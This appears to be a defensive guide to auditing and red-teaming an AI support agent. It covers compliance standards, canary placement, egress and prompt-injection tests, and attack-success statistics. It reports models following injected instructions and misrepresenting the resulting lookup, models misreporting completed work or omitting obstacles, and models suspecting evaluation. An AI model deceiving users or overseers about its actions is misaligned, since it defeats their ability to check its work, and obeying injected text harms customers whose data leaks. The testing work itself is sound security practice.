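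Companies often blur these terms. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the AI gateway LiteLLM was working to "recertify" for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, the general standard for information security. A SOC 2 audit produces an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, so the customer has to read the report to find out whether the opinion was favourable and which tests failed.

The customer should also check who did the audit. *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* traces SOC 2 to an older report, SAS 70, in which the supplier chose which controls the auditor examined. SOC 2 set fixed criteria and required managers to sign a statement about their controls. But the supplier still chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors who work quickly and keep clients happy get repeat business.

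IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve disputes this. According to Privaxi's *“SOC 2 in Two Weeks” Sounded Great*, Delve says independent auditors issue the opinions and its automatically generated documents were only starting points for customers to edit. Privaxi, which sells compliance services, considers the matter unresolved. Whoever is right, a customer can look up the audit firm and ask for some of the underlying evidence.

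### What six sets of criteria require

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, are both broad. The US standards agency NIST is adapting its general security catalogue, SP 800-53, for AI, and lists its progress in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. (NIST changed the name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance for developers, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has its own catalogue, which Bregkou (2026) describes in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*. The newest of the six, AIUC-1, is specifically for agents. Its text is attached to the *Response to Consultation* that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company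 (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026.

| Criteria | Version in use | Closest requirement on secrets, egress or leakage |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | 2017 criteria, with guidance revised in 2022 | Restrict who may send, move or remove information (criterion CC6.7) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Keep event logs while the AI system is in use; manage suppliers |
| NIST overlays | No final version | None for agents yet |
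| OWASP AISVS | 1.0 | "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule" (C9.4.3) |
| AI Controls Matrix | 1.1 | Controls on prompt injection (AIS-15) and on testing incident response (SEF-04) |
| AIUC-1 | 15 July 2026 | "prevent leakage of secrets in AI system inputs, outputs, logs, and credential storage" (A008) |

The SOC 2 criterion covers every exit in the exit register, but a company can meet it in many ways. The AICPA publishes more detailed "points of focus", but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company doesn't need a control for each one, as long as it and its auditor agree that its controls materially meet the criteria. An allowlist for the agent's sandbox would help meet CC6.7, but a company may be able to satisfy its auditor without one.

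The AICPA still publishes its 2017 criteria for SOC 2, as Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* confirms, but these may change. The AICPA is taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, and KPMG expects the new criteria to cover AI.

NIST has published little that an auditor could apply to an agent. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covers predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. Overlays for single agents and groups of agents are still only planned. An auditor can use SP 800-53 itself, which already includes a control for denying network traffic by default.

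GovTech Singapore's *Network Security* sets almost the same rule for government agencies, which must "deny network communications traffic by default" and allow exceptions. For traffic to the internet, it suggests allowlisting domains as well as hosts and ports. This is much closer to what the support agent's sandbox needs than the AI standards' general aims are, and an auditor can test it in a few minutes.

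OWASP also tries to make every requirement testable. Its standard has 191 requirements at three levels, and OWASP recommends at least the second level for most production systems, which would include the support agent. But a testable requirement can still be weak. A company that replaces its agent's credential every January meets C9.4.3, even though a credential that leaked in February could work for eleven months. The auditor should ask how quickly the company can revoke a credential as well as how often it replaces one.

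AIUC-1 has the most detail on agents. Requirement D003 covers restricting tool calls to approved functions and checking their parameters, and C006 includes blocking unsafe web addresses in the agent's output. In one example under A008, software acts much like a broker, fetching a credential only when a tool needs it instead of keeping it in the model's prompt.

However, the details are less strict than the headings. AIUC-1 divides its controls into "shoulds" and "mays". Removing secrets from logs is a "may", even though A008 names logs. A sandbox with network restrictions is also a "may", although restricting an agent to approved services is a "should". A company could probably get the certificate without these two optional controls, which are among the most important for the support agent. A customer should ask which optional controls the auditor assessed.

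AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while outside auditors assess the controls. According to a Cloud Security Alliance description of the process, AIUC's team also helps clients fix gaps before the tests. AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assessors could create false confidence, a warning that also applies to its own certificate.

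The AI Controls Matrix has 247 controls, and companies can either assess themselves (Level 1) or have an outside auditor do it (Level 2). A customer should check which level a supplier has, because at Level 1 nobody outside the company has tested anything. Bregkou lists incident response testing among the things the matrix adds to AIUC-1. This matters because AIUC-1 requires a written plan for security breaches, and a company can have a good plan for revoking keys without ever having tried it.

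### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist outsiders' attempts to exploit weaknesses and change how the systems are used, what they produce or how well they perform. Where appropriate, the provider also needs measures against AI-specific attacks, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

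The article doesn't mention allowlists, credential brokers or revocation times. Bregkou found no equivalent in the Act for 34% of the matrix's controls and explains that the Act doesn't prescribe infrastructure security. A company that has to comply will need one of the more detailed catalogues to decide what to build.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that answers questions about invoice exports probably isn't high-risk, so its customers will have to ask for these protections in their contracts.

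### Evidence for three of the support agent's controls

An auditor could accept anything from a written policy to a live test as evidence. The table lists the options for three of the support agent's controls, from the weakest evidence on the left to the strongest on the right.

| Control | Policy | Configuration | Logs | Repeated live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokered credentials | A rule against keys in the sandbox | Broker settings, and a sandbox that contains only placeholders | Broker's record of each request, matched against the ticketing system's own log | A program in the sandbox searches for a worthless test key that the broker holds |
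| Refused connections | A rule that the sandbox may reach only approved sites | The proxy's allowlist, with the history of changes | Every refusal, with time, program and destination | A program in the sandbox tries to reach an outside server that the company controls |
| Revocation | A response-time budget | Automatic revocation switched on, with permission to disable keys | Times of each alert and of the revocation that followed | The company leaks a harmless working key on purpose and times how long it keeps working |

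A policy proves only that someone wrote down an intention. The configuration is better evidence, but a screenshot shows it at one moment, and an engineer can change the setting an hour later. A change history records such edits. However, software doesn't always apply its settings, as happened with Copilot, and a change history can't show whether it does.

Logs record what happened over a whole period, so they are the usual evidence for a Type 2 report. An empty log is hard to interpret because the proxy may have been switched off. Comparing two separate logs helps. If the ticketing system recorded 4,000 updates by the agent and the broker recorded 3,900, then 100 updates used a key that the broker didn't control.

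The model's own account of its actions doesn't belong in the table. AIUC advises against treating a model's displayed reasoning as evidence because it may not match how the model reached its answer. The harness's records of tool calls, permissions and refusals are more reliable because ordinary software writes them.

A live test can show whether a control works when an empty log can't, because the attempt either gets through or leaves a refusal in the log. A company that runs one every day for six months can give an auditor about 180 dated results. Those results are strong evidence, but only for the routes the test covers. For example, a daily test of the sandbox's proxy wouldn't detect a leak through an image in a ticket note.

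### What the report leaves out

Suppose the accounting-software company has a favourable Type 2 report on its "hosted accounting platform". The auditor tested the servers, the customer database and how staff log in. The support agent reads from that database, but its harness, sandbox and ticketing connector aren't part of the described system, so the auditor didn't test them. The report can be accurate and still give the customer no evidence about the agent.

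The company decides where that boundary goes, and it has an incentive to leave out anything new or untidy. Auditors can challenge its choice, and the first item under audit management in Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* is to check whether the scope explicitly includes the AI functions. According to O'Bannon (2026) in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, the AICPA is also revising its rules for describing the system in a SOC 2 report.

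Subcontractors are another common gap. Under the carve-out method, a SOC 2 report names a subcontractor's service but excludes the subcontractor's controls. The support agent's model provider would normally be treated this way. The customer then needs the provider's own report, which may leave out the companies that host its models. Even Dragos couldn't identify every company on the routes it mapped, so a customer may not know all the companies whose reports it needs.

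A supplier's certificate also can't show how a customer has set up the product. AIUC argues that assessing the model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. It wants assessors to also examine the prompts, memory, tools, credentials, approval points and outside suppliers. AIUC sells that kind of assessment, but the ServiceNow case supports its argument, because the danger there came from a default setting that customers could change.

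AIUC-1 has the opposite gap. It has no equivalent for 104 of the matrix's 247 controls, and Bregkou attributes 97 of those omissions to a deliberate decision to leave subjects such as physical security, staff and employees' computers to SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A customer who wants both sets of controls audited needs two reports and has to check that they cover the same deployment.

The exit register makes this check fairly quick. The customer, or the company's own security team, checks whether each exit in the register appears in the report's system description. If an exit is missing, the company needs to supply other evidence for it.

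### When a yearly test is out of date

A penetration test covers the system as it was on the day of the test. Many companies commission one a year, which may be reasonable for a payroll system that rarely changes, but an agent can get a new model, a longer prompt and two more tools within a month.

Suppose the company changes something in the support agent every two weeks, and each change has a 2% chance of breaking a particular control without anyone noticing. The chance that the control still works after n changes is 0.98ⁿ, which is 89% after three months (six changes) and 59% after a year (26 changes). AIUC-1 requires outside tests of tool calls and of resistance to attack at least every three months, which is a sensible minimum for an agent like this. But a proxy could stay broken for up to three months between those tests, so the company should also repeat the simple live tests daily.

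Retesting after each important change is more efficient than retesting only on a fixed schedule. AIUC recommends a new assessment after changes such as a different model or provider, a new prompt, new tools, wider permissions or a different hosting arrangement. It recommends retesting only the affected controls if the company can show that the rest are unaffected. For example, a company that switches models needs to repeat its prompt-injection tests, but not its tests of the sandbox's proxy, which blocks the same addresses whichever model is running.

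The company needs to define "important" carefully. AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in evaluation results as an example of a change that needs approval. Adding a file-sharing site to the allowlist probably wouldn't affect the agent's evaluation results, but it could let an attacker take every file in the sandbox. Any change to the exit register should therefore trigger a test.

Some failures happen even when the company changes nothing. Salesforce's list of permitted image sources became dangerous when a domain on it expired. Attack methods also improve. Rehberger reported a way past Claude Code's auto mode soon after the mode had done well in an outside test. A customer reading a report should check when the period it covers ended, as well as its publication date. If the period ended in December and the company launched its agent the following March, the auditor can't have tested the agent.

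## Running the tests and reading the results

An audit report covers a past period, so the company with the support agent also needs tests it can repeat after every change. The programme below has seven steps: agree the rules, plant canaries, scan for seeded secrets, try connections, feed the agent hostile text, check the DLP filter and time how long a revocation takes. An auditor can run the programme or watch the company run it.

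### Rules and a control run

The company starts by writing down which systems the testers may access, when, and with which accounts. The testers take the list of routes from the exit register. Some routes pass through other companies' systems, so the testers have to check what the model provider and the ticketing supplier allow.

Most tests should run on a copy of the deployment filled with invented customer data. The copy needs the same model, prompt, harness and proxy settings as the live system, and the testers should record the version of each. Every test instruction should ask for something harmless, such as sending a fake account number to a server the company owns. The testers should stop if real customer data appears in that server's log or if the agent contacts anyone else's system, as the ARTEX agent did at WorkOS. One named person should be able to switch the agent off at any time.

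The testers also have to show that each attack could have worked. They run it against a copy of the system with the relevant control switched off, and the fake data should arrive. If it doesn't, a clean result with the control on isn't evidence that the control works, because the receiving server may have been down or the attack too weak. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way of training models to resist injection, reports a similar problem. Its researchers tried a program that improves attacks by trial and error, but against most of the defended models no attack succeeded, so the program had no success to learn from. They concluded that the failed run was not evidence that the models could resist an attacker who adapts.

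### One canary for each place

A canary can show where a leak began only if it exists in just one place. If the same fake key is in both the sandbox and the logs, you can't tell which one leaked when someone uses it. The support agent's canaries might look like this:

| Place | Canary | What its use would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Invented customer with an email address that exists nowhere else | The record has left the database |
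| Sandbox files | Working key to an empty cloud account | A file has left the sandbox |
| Credential broker | Key to a test service that holds nothing | The key has escaped from the broker |
| Agent's memory | Invented account number in one customer's notes | If it turns up in another session, the memories aren't separate |
| Log store | One-time link, written straight into the store | Someone has opened a link found in the logs |
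| Prompts to the model provider | One-time link, sent in a single request | Someone on the route has read the prompt and used the link |

Dragos used the last method on a far larger scale. The account number doesn't trigger an alert by itself, so the testers have to search outputs for it. The others can alert the company when someone uses them.

Canaries shouldn't have "test" or "canary" in their names, because a thief could then avoid them and a model might behave differently around them. The testers should keep the list of canaries where the agent can't read it. Before planting each canary, they should make an identical spare, use it from an outside computer and time how long the alarm takes to arrive. They should also find out which of the company's own security products open links automatically, because otherwise the mail filter will probably trigger the first alarm.

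### Secrets, connections and hostile text

To test the scanner, the company plants 20 worthless secrets in the places where real ones collect: a current file, a deleted commit, a side branch, an agent's settings file, a ticket, a chat and a log. Some should have a known provider's format and others should look like ordinary passwords. The formatted ones should be working keys to empty accounts, since a scanner that checks whether keys are live may ignore those that don't work. If the scanner finds 18 of the 20, its measured recall is 90%, but with only 20 secrets the true recall could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%.

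The connection test runs a program inside the sandbox, started through the agent's own tools. The program first downloads a library from the package store, which should succeed. It then tries to reach a server the company owns but hasn't put on the allowlist, using the server's hostname, its IP address and a redirect from a permitted site. It also looks up a made-up hostname on a domain whose name server the company runs. Finally, it tries to upload a harmless file to the model provider with a key from a second account, which would have revealed the flaw in Claude Cowork.

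OpenAI runs a tougher version of this test on its own research systems, where teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet from inside their sandboxes (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The support agent's company could give a capable model the same job for an afternoon, because the model may try routes that no engineer thought to script.

For the hostile-text test, the testers write instructions telling the agent to move a canary out through one of the exits in the register. They put these instructions wherever a stranger can write: the body of an email, an attachment, the linked web page and an older ticket. The customer's ordinary request should stay in the same email, and the testers should check that the agent still completes it, because an agent that crashes when it opens the attachment will leak nothing without having resisted the attack.

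This test mixes two questions, whether the model obeys the injected instruction and whether the controls hold if it does. The company should test the controls separately by replacing the model with a short script that makes the hostile tool calls. The script always carries out the attack, so the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a particular run. This is also the most direct way to check that a successful injection can do only limited damage.

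### Samples for the filter and a timed revocation

The DLP test uses invented messages that the testers know to be sensitive or harmless. A reasonable set is 300 messages with sensitive data and 3,000 harmless ones, written in the style and languages of the company's own tickets. Some of the sensitive messages should contain account numbers written with spaces, spelled out in words or split between two sentences. If the filter catches 285 of the 300, its recall is 95%, with a plausible range of about 92% to 97%. The harmless set has to be larger because false alarms outnumber true ones when sensitive messages are rare.

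For the revocation drill, one person posts a working key for an empty account to a public repository without warning the staff on call. A separate program tries the key every ten seconds and records when it stops working, which must be within the five minutes that the response-time budget allows. The program should also hold open a session that it started with the key, to check that the session ends too. At least one drill should take place at night.

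| Step | Pass condition | Evidence to keep | Common false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and control run | Owners have agreed in writing; each attack works with its control off | Signed scope; version of every component | The copy has stricter settings than the live system |
| Canaries | Each spare sets off its alarm; no planted canary does | Register of places and dates; alarm times | The alarm goes to a mailbox nobody reads |
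| Seeded secrets | Scanner finds every known format and alerts the owner | List of seeds, matched to alerts | All the seeds have formats the scanner already knows |
| Connections | Permitted ones work; forbidden ones fail | Proxy log, plus logs from the outside server and name server | The sandbox was offline, or the test ran in an ordinary terminal |
| Hostile text | No canary leaves; the agent finishes the customer's task | Exact input, tool calls and receiving server's log | The agent never opened the hostile content |
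| DLP samples | Recall and false-positive rate meet targets set beforehand | Every sample with its expected and actual result | The filter flags messages but doesn't stop them |
| Revocation | Key and open sessions stop working in time; the replacement works | Timed log from the separate program | Someone deleted the file and closed the alert |

### Traffic and canaries as the measure

None of this evidence relies on the agent's own account of what it did, which can be misleading. The security vendor Reco hid an instruction in a sales record and had Anthropic's Fable model draft a follow-up message. The model followed the instruction and looked up an unrelated company's deals, but told the user that the lookup was a quick check for overlapping business. A reviewer would probably have found that explanation sensible. However, the tool call contained the unrelated company's name, which proved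 that the attack had worked.

Models also misreport their work when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for false reports of completed actions, tool access or verification in coding tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. But thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about. An agent that omits a refused connection from its report could make a failed test look like a pass.

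Checking the receiving server's log avoids this problem. PromptArmor's link-preview test uses this log, and users can repeat the test after turning previews off to check that no request arrives. Checking the log also reveals leaks like those in *Silent Egress*, where the answer usually looked harmless.

An agent that detects a test is harder to evaluate. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testers can make their emails look ordinary, but they can't be sure the model believes the emails are real. The scripted test of the controls avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a model.

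### What a clean run proves

Suppose the agent leaks in a share p of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true leak rate were above the bound, a test run would show no leaks less than one time in 20.

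| Trials with no leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five successful revocation drills therefore don't rule out a process that fails almost half the time. The 300 clean trials are stronger evidence, but they still allow for a 1% leak rate, which is far too high if an attacker keeps trying. Over 1,000 attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one leak is 99.996% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), and the attacker can expect about ten.

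To keep the chance of any leak over 1,000 attempts below 5%, the company needs a leak rate of about 0.005% or lower. Proving that would take around 58,000 trials without a leak. Few companies will do this for a support agent, which is a good reason to rely on controls that don't depend on the model's choices. A proxy that blocks addresses not on its list will keep blocking them unless someone changes the settings or the software fails. A few trials per route are enough to check it, provided the company repeats them after every change.

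The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. For example, the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code's auto mode covered only 72 scenarios. The upper bound is 0.4% if all 720 attacks were independent, but 4.1% if the ten or so attempts at each scenario would all succeed or all fail, which leaves only 72 independent trials. Neither bound applied to Johann Rehberger's later attack, because the formula covers only the kinds of attack in the sample.

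Help Net Security warns that a large set of attacks from a red team (people or programs that attack a system to test it) may be the same attack repeated thousands of times. It also reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. Testers should group their attacks by method and count the groups. If they try 30 methods ten times each and no attack succeeds, the cautious upper bound on the success rate is 9.5%, based on 30 methods, rather than 1%, based on 300 attempts.

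### Attackers who change their approach

Testers write a fixed, or static, attack in advance and send it unchanged. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses the result of each attempt to write the next one. Many defences do well against sets of fixed attacks because their developers had seen those sets or at least knew the usual phrases, but a real attacker only has to find something the sets left out.

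*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each existing defence it tested, using the same tasks. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

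Adaptive attacks don't have to use many resources. *AutoDojo* (2026) improved its attacks with a limited number of calls to an ordinary language model and tested them against ten defences across five target models. One defence, a classifier called PIGuard, had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. Some defences held up better, especially those that restrict the system around the model.

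*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed against a program that attacked over hundreds of rounds. In a separate comparison with default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all the planted secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked them, but took longer.

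Ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it was the only defence that prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. By the formula, the leak rate for those attacks is below 0.02%. But the code checked only responses, so it wouldn't have caught a secret sent out in a web request. A company also has to know what to look for, which is much easier with three planted secrets than with everything a customer might consider private.

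Some defences have survived adaptive attacks. *PromptArmor* (2025), which shares a name with the security firm, describes a filter that kept error rates and attack success low when an automated tool optimised attacks against it. The test used the five best attack templates from one tool, so the result is useful but doesn't show that the filter would stop a better attacker. In tests by the developers of Progent, a tool-call gate, adaptive attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

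The attacker's skill can change the result more than the number of trials can. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in a small share. A company that relied on the human testers would have received a much more reassuring report about the same model.

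Attackers can also spread an attack over several messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% over a conversation. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the single-message rate was higher, at 64.9% compared with 30.9% over a conversation, so the testers need to try both. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks over a conversation from 88.3% to 43.5%, so it is worth recording the model's settings as well as its name.

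For the support agent, the company can copy the design of *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which retested Progent with a weaker model. It ran the same tasks repeatedly in three conditions: fixed attacks with no defence, fixed attacks with the defence, and adaptive attacks with the defence. The company needs the undefended condition to tell whether attacks fail because the defence works or because the attacks are weak.

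### Reading a system card

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. Several recent cards include a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that Gray Swan removes duplicate attacks and keeps those that worked on many models. The benchmark's scenarios include theft of private data, destruction of data and unwanted payments.

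The results below show why the number of attempts matters. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports the comparison with Claude Opus 5. The last two rows come from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
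| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same test | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same test, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same test | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same test | 15 | 27.0% |

The newer models are clearly harder to fool. But GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in one comparison and 27.0% in the other, so a buyer shouldn't use figures from different comparisons to rank Opus 5 against GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's card says that Gray Swan tested Claude models without their special protections against injection, while other developers' models may have had extra protections.

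The Opus 4.6 results also show that attempts aren't independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed well before the 200th try. The actual success rate by then was 78.6%, which suggests that attacks nearly always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An average can therefore hide a task in which attacks almost always succeed, so the company should ask for results on tasks like its own. Opus 4.6 had a 0% attack success rate over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that is very little evidence of how safely it reads email.

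New models may have another advantage. Anthropic notes that models used in the public competitions typically do worse on the resulting attacks, because people tailored the attacks to them. A model released after the competition faces attacks written for earlier models, so its score could get worse once people have had a few months to study it.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models scored too high on them to be told apart, so a high score on either one is little reassurance.

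A test with no successful attacks is easy to misread as proof that the problem is solved. Opus 5 with safeguards had no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, compared with a 3.7% success rate without them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the optimistic reading in its title. The safeguards very probably helped, but if each scenario is treated as one trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%, and that covers only attackers like the ones in the test.

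### Leaks with nobody attacking

Injection tests don't detect when an agent sends data to the wrong person by mistake. OpenAI tested for this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra wrongly disclosed data in 4.3% of the relevant cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 14.1%. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation lowered Sol's rate to 8.8% but made no real difference to Astra's, which was 4.5% with the policy. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so ordinary office work should produce fewer leaks.

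An agent can also reveal something that no single document contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) gives agents harmless tasks in which several tool results, read together, support a sensitive conclusion. In one matched pair of runs, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B received the same evidence. Qwen3-32B interpreted a marker in the records and reported that the person had a history with the courts. The task didn't require this information, and GPT-5.4 left it out.

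The benchmark scores completion and leakage separately, and its combined score rewards an agent only for doing both parts well, so an agent that refuses everything can't get top marks for privacy. The scoring relies on a language model, which agreed with human reviewers 90.3% of the time, so the benchmark can find large differences between models but can't confirm a leak rate of 1%. Searching for an exact canary is far more precise, but it can't detect a conclusion that the agent puts in its own words.

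Other benchmarks cover different parts of the problem. PrivacyLens, ConfAIde and CIMemories test whether a single agent discloses information that is inappropriate for the situation. TAMAS and *AgentLeak* (2026) cover multi-agent systems, including the messages agents send each other. *Loose Lips* (2026) compares several such benchmarks and adds a test of how leakage changes with the prompt, the model and the length of a conversation.

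Privacy tests that use fixed questions can also miss leaks. *Privacy in Action* (2025) found that its privacy checker reduced leakage on the fixed PrivacyLens set without making agents much less helpful. But *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) found that agents with privacy instructions could look robust in simple tests and then fail against a program that adapted its questions during a conversation. The risk grew with the size of the model asking the questions.

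The largest gap is that none of these tests follows data through a whole deployment. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) found that every benchmark it surveyed tests only one part of a system, such as a database, a tool or the agent's memory. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses longer business tasks and checks the outcome with fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. However, it focuses on attacks, and PromptArmor sells assessments of this kind of risk.

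The support agent's company can fill part of the gap with little effort. In the test copy, it gives every invented customer a unique account number and a unique phrase in their notes. It then sends 300 ordinary emails, none of them attacks, through the whole system and searches every reply, ticket, log and outgoing request for another customer's number or phrase. Any match in a place that customer's data shouldn't reach is a leak.

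### A completed findings table

The table below gives three results the company might record after a first round. Severity depends on what a stranger could obtain and how easily.

| | Sandbox connections | Images in ticket notes | Adaptive attacks on the email reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | Pass | Failure | Inconclusive |
| **What happened** | The proxy refused all 40 attempts over eight forbidden routes; the permitted download worked | In 3 of 300 trials, a support worker's browser sent a canary to the test server | No leak in 25 trials, but the attack also failed with the controls off |
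| **Evidence** | Proxy log; no matching requests on the outside server, which did record a control request from a laptop | Test server's log; saved notes containing the image addresses | Full transcripts; empty server logs from both versions |
| **Severity** | None now; high if the control later fails | High: any customer can send an email, and a note can contain another system's data | Provisionally high: a successful attack could expose a customer's record |
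| **Remedy** | None | Remove outside images from notes as well as replies; tighten the browser's image policy | Use a stronger attacker and confirm that it works on the undefended copy |
| **Retest** | Daily, and after any change to the proxy or allowlist | Scripted image in every output format, with no requests allowed; then repeat the 300 trials | At least 300 trials with varied methods, plus a scripted attempt to change the recipient |
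| **Owner** | Platform team | Application team | Security team |

The image failure needs fixing immediately, even though it occurred in only 3 of the 300 trials. At that rate, 1,000 hostile emails would cause about ten leaks. The retest starts with the script because it can check the fix in a few minutes, without waiting for the model to fail again.

Nothing leaked in the adaptive test, but the company shouldn't record it as a pass, because the attacker couldn't break an undefended copy either. Even with a competent attacker, the leak rate could still be as high as 11.3% after 25 trials without a leak. The company should keep the finding open, set a date for the retest, and not give the agent access to more data before then.
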